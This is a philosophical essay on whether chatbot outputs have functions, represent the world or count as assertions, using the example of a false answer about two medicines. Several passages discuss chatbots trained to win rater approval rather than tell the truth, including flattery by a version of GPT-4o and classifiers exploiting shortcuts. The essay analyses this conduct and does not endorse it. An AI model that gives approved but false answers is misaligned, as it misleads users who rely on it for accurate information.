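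If he is right, the engineers' intentions can give the chatbot as a whole the function of answering questions, but they cannot give any part of it the function of tracking drug interactions. We could not then use those intentions to trace the false answer to a part that had failed to perform its function.

Iwan Williams replies in a conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (ESPP, 2026). He had relied on feedback in training when he wrote about language models the year before, but now proposes what he calls deployment functions. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

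A component gets its function from how it helps the whole system do its job, whether or not anyone knows that it helps in that way. Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of those structures, but Williams contends that forming them was still the minerals' function, because it contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for.

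Suppose a certain pattern of activity inside the chatbot normally appears when two medicines interact badly, and this pattern leads the chatbot to warn people. The pattern's deployment function is then to carry the information that the medicines interact badly. If the pattern fails to appear for the woman's two medicines, the component has malfunctioned. Cummins could say only that it had played a different part, while Williams can also say that the chatbot's internal state misrepresents the medicines. This matters to Williams because his main subject is what such states are about.

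Selected-effect accounts can accommodate these points too, so Williams needs another reason to prefer his own account. He appeals to the aims of interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal parts do so that they can predict failures, fix bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. He points out that these aims concern the tasks people use a model for now, and that its parts may have acquired different roles in training.

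The concrete example supports Williams's reply to Hurshman well, but it gives less support to the view that function depends on present use rather than history. If Roman builders kept a recipe because harbour walls made with it lasted, then the minerals' effect on the walls helps explain why later concrete contained them. A selected-effect theorist could reach Williams's verdict from that history alone. Separating the two views would require a batch of concrete that someone mixed by accident and then used in a harbour for the first time.

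The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory meant to explain how anything can be about anything else would be circular if its functions depended on people's intentions, because intentions are already about things. Williams can avoid the circle by taking human minds for granted and explaining only AI systems. But then what the chatbot's states represent and the standard its answers have to meet both depend partly on what people want from the chatbot. By definition, other people's wants cannot give the chatbot an internal reason.

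### Whether gradient descent is selection

The selected-effect accounts could provide a standard that depends less on anyone's wishes, but only if training is a kind of selection. Natural selection acts on variation among living things, as when animals whose hearts pump better leave more descendants. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights, changes a single set of numbers. It calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would improve the score, then shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. The slightly different models in that comparison never exist, so none of them can outcompete the others or die out.

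Learning in animals raises the same difficulty, and selected-effect theorists have mostly accepted it. Mann and Pain describe a rat that presses a lever more often because pressing it brings food. They say that the disposition to press "proliferates", meaning that it becomes more likely to occur than other dispositions the rat might have shown. The ancestors of today's lever press are earlier presses by the same rat. Mann and Pain acknowledge that nobody has settled how learning relates to natural selection, but they think the theory requires only some similarity between the two that helps to explain why the behaviour exists.

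Reinforcement learning is quite similar to the rat's training. The chatbot actually produces different answers to a question, and their scores explain which kinds become more common. Pretraining is less similar, because it makes the next token in the training text more probable even if the model would hardly ever have produced it. It is more like training a rat by moving its paw to the lever each time.

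This difference weakens the case for calling pretraining selection but probably doesn't destroy it. On Garson's view, retention is enough, and pretraining retains the internal arrangements that improve predictions and alters those that worsen them. Even if gradient descent is too unlike natural selection to count, developers afterwards train several versions of a model, test them and release one. This is selection among real variants on any definition, although people do the selecting.

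Whether it matters that people do the selecting depends on what the theory is for. Those who want to explain where aboutness comes from need a selection process that involves no intentions. Selection by developers who pick the most accurate version, or by raters who read the answers, doesn't meet that requirement because these people intend something. Someone who asks only whether the chatbot's false answer is a malfunction doesn't need the requirement.

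### True answers and approved answers

Even if training does select for an effect, it can be unclear which one. Suppose raters compared 1,000 pairs of answers about medicines and preferred the true answer every time. Training then reinforced true answers, which were also the answers raters approved of. If the chatbot later tells the woman something false that a rater would have liked, it has failed to tell the truth but succeeded in winning approval. The 1,000 comparisons don't show which of these was its function, because raters approved of the true answer in every pair.

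There is a quick argument that it was for approval. The training program had no access to the truth about medicines and responded only to what the raters chose. Once we know that a rater approved an answer, learning that it was also true tells us nothing more about whether training reinforced it:

*p*(reinforced | approved, true) = *p*(reinforced | approved)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Mann and Pain use the idea to describe the boundaries of living systems, and they illustrate it with drivers who wear coats. These drivers have more accidents because people wear coats in the rain, when accidents are more likely. Once we know that it is raining, the coat makes no difference to the risk.

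But the same reasoning would give strange results for hearts. Hearts that pumped well became more common because animals that had them left more offspring. Once we know how many offspring an animal left, knowing how well its heart pumped tells us little more about how far its type of heart spread. Yet nobody concludes that hearts are for producing offspring rather than pumping blood. Pumping is the heart's function because it explains why those animals left more offspring. By the same logic, as Williams saw it in 2025, telling the truth is the chatbot's function if its answers win approval because they are true.

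Often the truth of a chatbot's answers will explain only some of a rater's choices. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 comparisons the rater looked the medicines up, and in the other 100 she chose the answer that sounded surer, which also happened to be true. Truth explains 900 of her choices and confidence explains 100. Training adjusted the same weights in response to all of them, without any information about her reasons. One could say that the chatbot is for telling the truth because that explains most of the choices, that it has two functions, telling the truth and sounding confident, which happened not to conflict, or that there is no fact about which function it has. Selected-effect accounts do not obviously favour any of these answers.

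The philosopher Jerry Fodor identified a more general form of the difficulty, which he called the disjunction problem. In Landau and Keren's explanation, a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, but a horse in poor light can trigger it too. One needs a reason to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is always right. Selected-effect theorists reply that the state's function depends on the normal conditions in which selection favoured it. This helps with the horse if good light was normal when the state proved useful, but it helps less with the chatbot, because the training conditions included both the rater who looks things up and the rater who goes by tone.

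Training for correctness narrows the gap between rewarded answers and true ones but doesn't close it. If a program checks answers against a table of known drug interactions, the answers that match the table are the true ones until researchers discover an interaction the table lacks. Still, the table's compilers presumably relied on studies of what the medicines do to people, so its entries depend more on the facts than a hurried rater's impression does.

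Coincidences of this kind cause practical trouble in medical image classifiers. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine*, describe classifiers that take shortcuts by relying on non-medical information in the images. If a hospital puts a small mark on the scans of its sickest patients, for example, a classifier can score well in training by detecting the mark. They note that developers usually discover a shortcut only when the system starts to misclassify images in which the correlation does not hold.

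When such a classifier labels a sick patient healthy because the scan has no mark, it is clearly malfunctioning by the standard of its deployment function, since the hospital uses it to find disease. Whether it is malfunctioning by the standard of its training history is less clear. Training retained the part that detects marks because detecting them raised the score, and it raised the score because the marks were correlated with disease.

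Landau and Keren give two reasons for caution about looking inside a chatbot to see whether its internal states track truth or approval. A correlation between an internal state and a feature of the world does not establish that the state represents that feature, and where truth and approval always coincide, anything that correlates with one will also correlate with the other. They also report a mathematical result from Gröger and colleagues (2026) that as models grow, so does the number of possible chance correlations between their activity and any property a researcher might look for.

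Researchers can still build cases in which the true answer differs from the one that would win approval, and see which the chatbot gives. The results show what training produced, but a selected-effect theorist can treat them only as indirect evidence of what training selected for, just as an animal's behaviour in a zoo is indirect evidence of what its ancestors did.

### Trained for one task, used for another

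Body parts often take on new uses as species evolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of penguins. Natural selection favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flight, but their flippers are not for flying now. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith have each proposed that recent selection determines a trait's function. If that is right, a chatbot's functions come mainly from the later stages of training. Mechanisms that became good at predicting text during pretraining could now have the function of answering questions, provided that later training kept them because graders favoured the answers they produced.

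Once the company releases the chatbot, its weights stop changing and there are no variants left for selection to act on. Peter Schwartz suggests that traits that no longer vary keep their function as long as they are still useful. If this applies to a chatbot, its function depends partly on present use, although the account was supposed to rest on history. The account must then also specify whom the chatbot has to be useful to.

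Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that theories which base representation on function gained their credibility when applied to creatures without language, whose functions include feeding and fleeing. He thinks these theories lose their explanatory force when applied to systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy. His objection is strong for a base model that has only learned to continue text. It is weaker for a model whose graders ran its code or looked up its claims about medicines, because those answers' scores depended on more than how they read.

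Williams's account handles the change of task most simply, because on his view training history is irrelevant. But his definition may be too broad, since it counts anything people use a system to do as one of its functions. If a man uses the chatbot to predict lottery numbers, that becomes one of its functions, and the chatbot malfunctions whenever its prediction is wrong. The obvious remedy is to count only the uses that the company intends or invites. But a company might announce that its chatbot is not for medical questions while knowing that millions of people ask them. If the announcement determines the chatbot's function, the chatbot was working properly when it gave the woman a false answer.

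A company can also deploy one system for several purposes. If it deploys a chatbot both to answer questions and to keep subscribers, and flattery helps keep them, the components that produce flattery have a deployment function too. It is then no longer indeterminate whether the system's function is to tell the truth or to win approval, because it has both functions and they conflict. The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a research programme whose members include Williams, lists as open questions how a system's tasks relate to its training objectives and what part the intentions of users and designers play.

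None of these accounts implies that a system pursues what it is for. The essayist Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in 2026 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. A celibate monk also has a brain that evolution shaped to promote reproduction. Alexander argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" is like calling a person just a reproduction machine, because both confuse what a process optimises with what happens inside the system it produces.

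He adds that the comparison is slightly off, because reproduction corresponds to the AI company's profits. The closer human counterpart of predicting tokens is predicting what one will sense next, which many neuroscientists think is how brains learn. As an example from inside a model, he cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents its position in the line with spiral shapes in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare lengths. Even when the task is to predict a token, the mechanism looks nothing like a table of which tokens tend to follow which.

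Alexander is criticizing people who belittle language models, but his distinction also limits what their admirers can claim. If training on likely text does not show that a model aims at likely text, then training on true answers does not show that it aims at truth. The monk's case also shows that a function is different from a reason, because his reproductive organs keep the function that natural selection gave them even though he has no reason to use them for it.

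### A model with no history

Donald Davidson has an example like Millikan's instant lion, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a duplicate of a human being. In a version for AI, a fault fills a disk with random numbers that happen to be exactly the weights of a widely used chatbot. Somebody finds the disk and runs the model, and when the woman asks it about her medicines, it gives the same answer the original would have given.

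On a strict selected-effect account, the original's answer may be a malfunction, but the duplicate's cannot be, because nothing selected the duplicate for anything. This reasoning doesn't apply to an ordinary copy on another server, which has its weights because the original was trained.

Landau and Keren report that Shea takes a middle position on Davidson's duplicate. In Shea's view, the duplicate has no settled representations at first, but acquires them as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This may never happen to the model on the disk, because if its weights stay fixed, it can answer questions for years without learning from any of them. Followers of Shea would have to say either that the model never acquires functions or that its users' habits can stabilise them from outside.

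If a system's function comes from its use, a chance duplicate of a trained model has a function as soon as somebody uses it to answer questions. This seems the more sensible view for users, since an answer could harm them just as much whichever copy produced it. It also suits an engineer who wants to repair the model, since the same change to the same weights would fix both copies. But accounts that base function on training history can help to explain why the original is usually right about medicines, whereas the duplicate is accurate only by luck.

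### Whether a function gives a system interests

Many people would say that water is good for a plant, even though plants have no experiences, as far as anyone knows. One explanation is that a plant's roots and leaves have functions, and what helps them perform those functions is in the plant's interest. The philosopher John Basl has argued that if selection can give a plant interests in this way, there is no good reason to deny them to machines. If he is right, a chatbot that training selected for its accuracy could have an interest in being accurate, and so something like a stake. Basl thinks, however, that people need not worry about any interests that present machines have on this basis.

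The philosopher Parisa Moosavi takes the opposite view. She assumes that ordinary artifacts have no good of their own, and argues that machine learning brings a machine no closer to having one. On this view, training a chatbot benefits its users rather than the chatbot itself, just as sharpening a knife benefits the cook.

Basl's side can answer that a knife is too simple a comparison, since nobody selects a knife's dispositions by rewarding some of its behaviour. But crops have a long history of selection, and they suggest that selection for a trait is not enough to make the trait good for the thing that has it. Wild wheat spreads by dropping its ripe seeds. Early farmers harvested and replanted the ears that held together, and so selected wheat that keeps its seeds on the stalk. Keeping them there is now a selected effect that is good for farmers, but it would make a stalk growing wild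 worse off. One could say that it is good for wheat as a lineage, which covers far more land than it would without farmers, but the individual stalk gains nothing when somebody mills its grain.

This idea of function does not supply the missing step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that those who base representation on functions may all accept that a thing's having a function implies nothing about what ought to happen without a further premise. Moosavi's opponents need the premise that performing a function is good *for the thing that has it*. They may be able to defend this for plants, whose roots and leaves mostly serve the plant itself, but the chatbot's accuracy serves the woman rather than the chatbot.

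If training can give a system interests, a chatbot's interests would depend on what its training selected for. The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o would then plausibly have had an interest in pleasing its users, and OpenAI would have acted against that interest by withdrawing the model.

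## Whether users are the ones the outputs are produced for

Ruth Millikan, who holds that functions come from past selection, includes the audience in her account of signals because a signal achieves little until somebody acts on it. A signal passes from a producer, the mechanism that makes it, to a consumer, the mechanism or person that acts on it. The signal's meaning depends on what has to be true for the consumer's response to succeed.

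Vervet monkeys give one alarm call for leopards and another for eagles. Vervets on the ground run up into the trees when they hear the leopard call, and look up or run into the bushes when they hear the eagle call. Climbing a tree uses energy and interrupts a meal, but it benefited the hearers in the past because a leopard was near often enough. So the call means that a leopard is near. It doesn't mean that the caller is frightened, even if the caller always is, because climbing wouldn't have helped the hearers if the caller was frightened but there was no leopard.

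Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, states Millikan's account more exactly. A signal *R* represents a state of the world *S* when two conditions hold:

1. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making *R* when *S* obtains.
2. The consumer has the function of bringing about some effect, and the simplest explanation of how it has managed this in the past has to mention *S*.

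The word "simplest" excludes background conditions such as gravity, which every climb also depends on. *S* does not have to be common. Artiga points out that sperm has the function of fertilising an egg, although an egg is rarely present. Similarly, the call would still mean "leopard" even if most leopard calls were false alarms.

Millikan thinks simple signals also direct the consumer's actions. A hen's food call shows her chicks where there is food and directs them to go and eat it. Similarly, the chatbot's answer to the woman with the headache describes two medicines, but in practice she treats it as permission to take the tablet.

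A user with a headache who asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together fits the condition on consumers well. She wants to get rid of the headache without poisoning herself, and acting on the answer achieves that only if the medicines are safe together. The condition on producers is harder to meet, since the chatbot must give such answers because they help people like her. Karen Neander and Fred Dretske would drop the consumer and let a signal mean whatever its producer is supposed to detect, so on their view an answer could be about medicines without being for anybody.

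### Who acts on an answer and who shapes it

Vervets that hear a call act on it. Many of them are the caller's relatives and share its disposition to call, so their survival also helps explain why vervets still call. In a chatbot's history, the people and programs that act on the outputs are different from those that help explain why the chatbot produces them.

The woman acts on the answer, but whether she gets better has no effect on the model's weights. OpenAI has used thumbs-up ratings in training, but a rating shows only that a user liked an answer when reading it. Some users provide better evidence without meaning to, such as a programmer who pastes an error message back into the chat after the code fails. A company that trained on such conversations could select answers partly by whether they worked for the person who asked.

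A human rater shapes the answers, but she doesn't have the headache. She can do her job well even when an answer is false, because she can mark it down. She is like a dog breeder who keeps the puppies that bark at strangers. The breeder decides which dogs there will be, but the barking is useful to the householder who hears it at night and checks the door. A breeder who knows what householders need may still produce dogs that serve them well, and a rater who looks up medical claims may help produce answers that serve the woman with the headache.

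Williams describes the reward model as a proxy for the human reviewers, so it succeeds when its score matches what they would have preferred. If the reward model were the consumer, "the two are safe together" would have to mean something like "a reviewer would like this answer". The reward model also doesn't fit Millikan's model well, because training rewards the chatbot for getting a high score, not for helping the reward model predict correctly. An answer that gets a high score it shouldn't is rewarded just as much, so the chatbot is more like the stingless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes than like the vervet.

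A program that compares an answer with a known solution doesn't put the answer to use either. A computer that runs code against tests does use the code, for example to sort a list of names, and it succeeds only if the code is right. The computer therefore both uses the output and helps shape it. It doesn't benefit from the sorted list, but Millikan's conditions require only that it have a function, which its makers and users can give it if functions can come from design.

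The model also uses its own text. Many language models add each token they produce to their input before producing the next, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose a user needs 3 tablets a day for 12 days and already has 8. A model that writes out its working may write "12 × 3 = 36", take the 36 as input, subtract 8 and answer that she needs 28 more. If training for correctness reinforced this habit because the later step came out right when the earlier one was right, then the later step is a consumer in Millikan's sense. The producer and the consumer can belong to the same individual, as in Artiga's example of a salamander that hunts less when a mechanism inside it detects the smell of a snake.

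So the working may be for the model even if the answer is not, but only if the later step uses the 36. If the model would have answered 28 whatever it had written, it did not use the working, however helpful the working looks to the user. No later step uses the final answer unless the conversation continues.

The philosopher Mallory finds consumers inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, each working on the numbers it receives from the layer before, so a later layer can be the consumer of what an earlier one produces. This could give content to patterns of activity inside the model, but it does not make the sentence on the woman's screen a signal to her. What the patterns are about also still depends on what counts as success for the later layer.

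### Three senses of "for the user"

Someone who says that a chatbot's answers are for users may mean that the chatbot addresses them to users, that the company designed the chatbot for users, or that the chatbot gives those answers because of their effects on users.

It takes very little for an output to be addressed to someone. The chatbot's reply responds to the woman's question and calls her "you", but a recorded message that thanks callers for waiting also says "you". Design depends on what the company intended, and most companies would truthfully say that they built their chatbots for people like her, among other reasons. Selection by effects depends on what happened during training and afterwards, regardless of what the reply says or what the company intended.

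An answer can be for someone in one of these senses but not in another. In some school examinations, pupils address a letter of complaint to an imaginary hotel manager, but they have learned to write in a way that earns marks from examiners. Manufacturers design cat food for cats, but they keep the varieties that owners buy, and an owner may choose by the picture on the tin. A flower's colours exist because of their effects on insects, although nobody designed them or addressed them to anyone.

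The chatbot addresses its answer to the woman, and the company probably designed it for her. Its effects on people like her have shaped it much less, and mostly through what those people approved of. Sceptics who say that outputs inform people only because people use them that way can accept that the chatbot addresses her and was designed for her, so a friendly tone or a mission statement is no evidence against their view.

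Even selecting outputs by their effects on users would not be enough to make users the ones they are produced for. The lights and sounds of slot machines have been heavily selected for their effects on players, and the players lose money. Millikan requires a producer to help its consumer, so answers selected because they kept users talking would not meet her condition.

### Whether learning from text can concern the world

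In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that a language model's outputs could be about anything outside language. Grindrod (2024) explains Butlin's reasoning in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. A system's outputs can be right or wrong about the world only if it has a function that concerns the world. A language model's functions come from its training, and pretraining rewards only predicting words, so the model acquires no function that concerns medicines, cities or anything else words stand for. Grindrod notes that Butlin has since changed his position.

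Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a related point with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying to one of them. It can produce a sensible message about coconuts although it cannot connect the word with a coconut. The message seems to mean something only because the person receiving it reads meaning into it.

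Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think a trained chatbot can do better than the octopus. On their account, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system uses the state because it carries that information, and carrying it is the state's function. Text can supply the information because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their words still refer to it.

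They argue, for much the same reason as Williams, that later training can supply the function. If judges rank answers solely by how truthful they are, training preserves internal states that track the facts because they track the facts, and doing so becomes the function of those states. Nobody corrects the octopus in the story, and its situation would have been different if graders had cared whether it was right about coconuts.

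Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this argument to areas in which training emphasised accuracy. If raters checked only a chatbot's answers about history, it might have states whose function is to track battles but none whose function is to track drug interactions. They also do not claim that such a model understands anything or has any idea of truth.

They make a more cautious case for pretraining alone. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising phrases. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal patterns that encoded which squares were empty, which held the current player's pieces and which held the opponent's. When researchers altered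 the pattern for one square so that it encoded an opponent's piece as the current player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

Butlin could reply, as in the original argument, that the board matters to the model only as a means of predicting the next move. But vervets respond to leopards only to stay alive, and their calls are still about leopards. If later layers predict moves correctly only when an earlier pattern matches the board, Millikan's conditions favour reading the pattern as a representation of the board. It is less clear how far this extends beyond Othello, which has a fixed board and strict rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text rarely provides such a clear signal.

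Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's outputs mean anything, since it is a fairly marginal procedure and models were impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since some very simple animals have internal states with content. That seems right, but their view has an awkward consequence, which they accept. A model that happened to reach a trained chatbot's exact weights through pretraining alone would, like the chance duplicate on the disk, lack some of the chatbot's content, although no behavioural test could reveal the difference.

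Williams also takes success conditions from training history, but he asks for a further test. A model's internal states may mirror geography, for instance, only because the way people write about cities mirrors it too. To find out whether the states track the facts or the word patterns, researchers need cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a layer's activity to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word patterns instead, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

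In 2023, Chen and colleagues found partial evidence that two models used an internal pattern matching a city's true latitude and longitude. When the researchers shifted the models' activity away from that pattern, the models became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Williams's first reservation is that the researchers did not test the rival explanation from word patterns. His second is that they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had only been pretrained, so on his account success for them meant producing probable text.

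Cojocariu objects to the whole approach because a chatbot's contact with the world comes from its raters. A rater compares an answer with beliefs she formed by living in the world, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text. In biology, he argues, the organism whose states acquire content is also the one whose survival drives the selection, whereas a chatbot is selected through contact with the world that only the rater has.

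The vervets are a problem for this argument, because the hearers' survival helps select for the caller's signal. Artiga's beavers pose the same problem, since one beaver slaps the water with its tail and the others escape. Millikan always meant her model to cover cases where the producer and consumer are different individuals. Cojocariu could reply that the beavers all live in the same river and face the same dangers, whereas a chatbot doesn't live in its users' environment or face their dangers.

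He supports this point with a story about settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because there is no breathable air outside. The model may keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it is trained on text written on Mars. The example shows how badly a model can serve its users when their world differs from the one described in its training text. But an aunt on Earth who knew nothing about conditions on Mars might write the same advice in a letter, and her words would still mean something, even though the settlers would call the advice wrong.

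### Whether the words already have a meaning

Grindrod himself thinks the words a model produces are meaningful because they belong to a language that people had been using long before, and that this is enough. He allows that the model's internal states may not be about anything, and thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for content there.

One version of Grindrod's argument draws on Gareth Evans's work on names. A community maintains a body of information about Aristotle that began with people who knew him. People today can use that information to refer to Aristotle, although none of them could recognise him. Grindrod suggests that a language model can refer to him in the same way. Unlike people, it relies on information that began with others for every name it uses, because it has no direct contact with anyone or anything.

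Another version uses Millikan's theory of language, on which words and grammatical forms survive because both speakers and hearers benefit from them. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs, and people would presumably stop listening to them if they never did. A particular sentence inherits this function from earlier ones even if it fails to perform it. A sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand doesn't inherit the function, because the history of the words played no part in producing it. A language model produces a word because of how people have used it, so its words do belong to the same lineage as theirs.

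This account gives the woman a role that the training process did not. If Grindrod is right, she is the latest of many people who have heard sentences of this kind and needed them to be true. The sentence's function is to give her a true belief, even if no grader ever considered whether an answer would help her. But that function comes from English, so it is the same whether developers trained the chatbot carefully or trained it to flatter.

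Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, because a speaker's intentions are needed to determine what an expression means on a given occasion and language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat for the animal and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see her mistake. Most people would judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. When a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal and can fly, Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about which meaning "bat" has. In their view, readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and people can learn from it.

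This would mean that the chatbot told the woman nothing, true or false, and that she made up the message herself from a string of characters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also worry about words like "safe", whose meaning depends on context, as the meaning of "tall" does. The medicines may be safe together for most adults at a low dose and dangerous for someone with weak kidneys. A pharmacist who called them safe could say which patients and doses she meant. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the question of what the chatbot meant has no answer.

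But even if a speaker's intentions are needed to choose between a sentence's possible meanings, the sentence may have those possible meanings without them. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but nobody could take it to mean that the milk has gone off. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that sounds and marks could mean anything in some possible language, and that only a speaker's attitudes connect them with English. Grindrod would say that the model's training on English has already connected its outputs with the language.

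Their case that models lack the right attitudes is weaker. They point out that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means an animal or sports equipment. That is true when the text first enters the network, but Grindrod explains that later layers replace this encoding with one that depends on the surrounding words. They also describe fine-tuning as more training in predicting tokens, which fits instruction tuning but leaves out reinforcement learning, where graders score the model's own answers. The intentions they require are modest, since they say that an implicit intention consists in connections from internal representations to behaviour, which a speaker need not be able to put into words. Experiments like the one on Othello-GPT could help to settle whether a model has such connections.

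They also imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but means something very different. They argue that a model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and that meaning therefore makes no difference to what a model produces. But it is hard to see how the texts could stay the same, since people who used "coconut" to mean leopard would be unlikely to write that coconuts are good in curry.

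*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) defends the ordinary view that chatbots produce meaningful text, without crediting them with intentions or any other mental states. Other defenders of this view have proposed revising the theory of meaning to make room for machines, but Stone and Stojnić think that a proper theory of human language already covers chatbots. People usually have communicative intentions, but what they say can differ from what they have in mind. If a pharmacist intends to say "once a day" but says "twice a day", her words still mean twice a day, and a patient who follows them takes too much.

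They call meaning "a low bar", and add that calling a chatbot's text meaningful does not endorse it. "The two are safe together" means the same thing whether the company trained the chatbot on checked medical answers or on whatever made users come back. The meaning determines what would make the sentence true, but it gives the woman no reason to believe it.

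## Whether the outputs count as assertions or as bullshit

A sentence can have a meaning without anyone claiming that it is true, as when an actor says "the two are safe together" on stage. When a pharmacist says it to a customer, she asserts it, meaning that she presents it as true and is answerable to the customer if it turns out to be false. The woman with the headache got the same sentence from a chatbot, and philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot, or anyone else, asserted it.

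### Liars and bullshitters

Some philosophers would call what she got "bullshit". Harry Frankfurt used the word in a 1986 essay for speech whose author does not care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth because he wants to lead someone away from it. A man who lies to the police about where he spent Friday needs to know where he really was, or he might tell them the truth by accident. By contrast, a student who wants to sound as if he has done the reading does not care whether his sentences are true, as long as they impress the teacher.

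*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that a bullshitter may not deceive people about the facts or about what he believes, but does deceive them about what he is trying to do. When a student bullshits about a book, for example, his teacher thinks he is trying to say something true about it.

The post is about a 2024 paper of the same name by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, as the student's is. Soft bullshit requires only the lack of concern for truth. One of Frankfurt's examples seems to be soft. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels,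 but she was hardly trying to make him think she did.

"ChatGPT is Bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. Any intentions it does have come from its design, which aims to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. ChatGPT may be right more often than chance because true sentences are often likely ones, but good human bullshitters are often right too.

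They are more tentative about hard bullshit. In their view, ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech. They compare its development to artificial selection, and appeal to the view that selection can give a thing something like an aim. ChatGPT's aim would then be to pass for a conversational partner with beliefs and intentions, which would mislead people about what it is doing. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about minds.

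Their account also explains why they dislike the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements. The same process produces ChatGPT's true and false statements, whereas the word implies that a process that normally perceives the world has broken down. On this view, the false answer about the medicines was not a malfunction.

### Whether a thing that cares about nothing can be indifferent

*ChatGPT is bullshit* drew the objection that indifference is an attitude. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, argues that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent. The philosopher Ethan Landes thinks the absence of an agent supports the charge that chatbots bullshit. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025), he writes that when a chatbot names the capital of Canada, "There's nothing there to do the caring", and he concludes that it is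 bullshitting even when it names the right city.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge that a rock cares about nothing either, and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT produces text that looks like statements of fact. But a talking thermometer also produces what sound like statements of fact, such as that the room is at 19 degrees, and it has no intentions. Hardly anyone would call its readings bullshit, presumably because its makers built it to be right. If so, the chatbot's lack of concern for the truth cannot be what makes its answers bullshit. Only its function could, so the argument depends on the claim that this function is to sound human.

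That claim fits pretraining well, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater say little about the later stages, in which graders score whole answers. Their own case for hard bullshit relies on selection, and if selection can give a chatbot the aim of passing for a person, training for correctness can presumably give it the aim of being right.

They could reply that a checking program rewards only a match with a recorded answer. They make a similar claim about chatbots that consult databases, which they think use the results to make their text more convincing. But a quiz contestant who wants only the prize money is also trying to match a recorded answer. He isn't bullshitting, because if the question is about the capital of Chad, he has to find out what it is to win.

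"Bullshit" may therefore suit some of a chatbot's outputs and not others. A model might have learned arithmetic from checked answers and its reassuring manner from raters who liked it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats indifference to truth as something that varies and can be measured, and links training for approval to greater indifference. If raters' approval shaped the answer about the two medicines more than any check for accuracy did, "bullshit" describes it quite well.

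Landes thinks people can learn even from a bullshitter. He imagines visiting a gallery with a friend and, to hide his boredom, remarking that the village behind Monet's haystacks shows both stasis and change. The friend looks closely and sees that it does. When Landes confesses that he was making it up, she loses nothing, because she checked the painting herself. He says that things we can check this way are within our "epistemic reach", and he recommends using chatbots only for output we can check, such as computer code that we can run.

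The woman cannot check the medicines in this way before her headache goes, so by Landes's rule she should not rely on the answer. The rule seems too strict, because he assumes that one can infer nothing from a statement whose author does not care about the truth. Suppose 97 out of 100 of a chatbot's answers about common medicines are right. Someone who knows this learns a good deal from the next answer, just as she would from a thermometer with a good record, though she still cannot tell whether that particular answer is wrong.

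### Two conditions on assertion

Whether a chatbot can assert is partly separate from whether it bullshits, since human bullshitters assert things all the time and people can hold them to what they say. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two conditions for being an asserter. An asserter must produce outputs with descriptive functions, meaning they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

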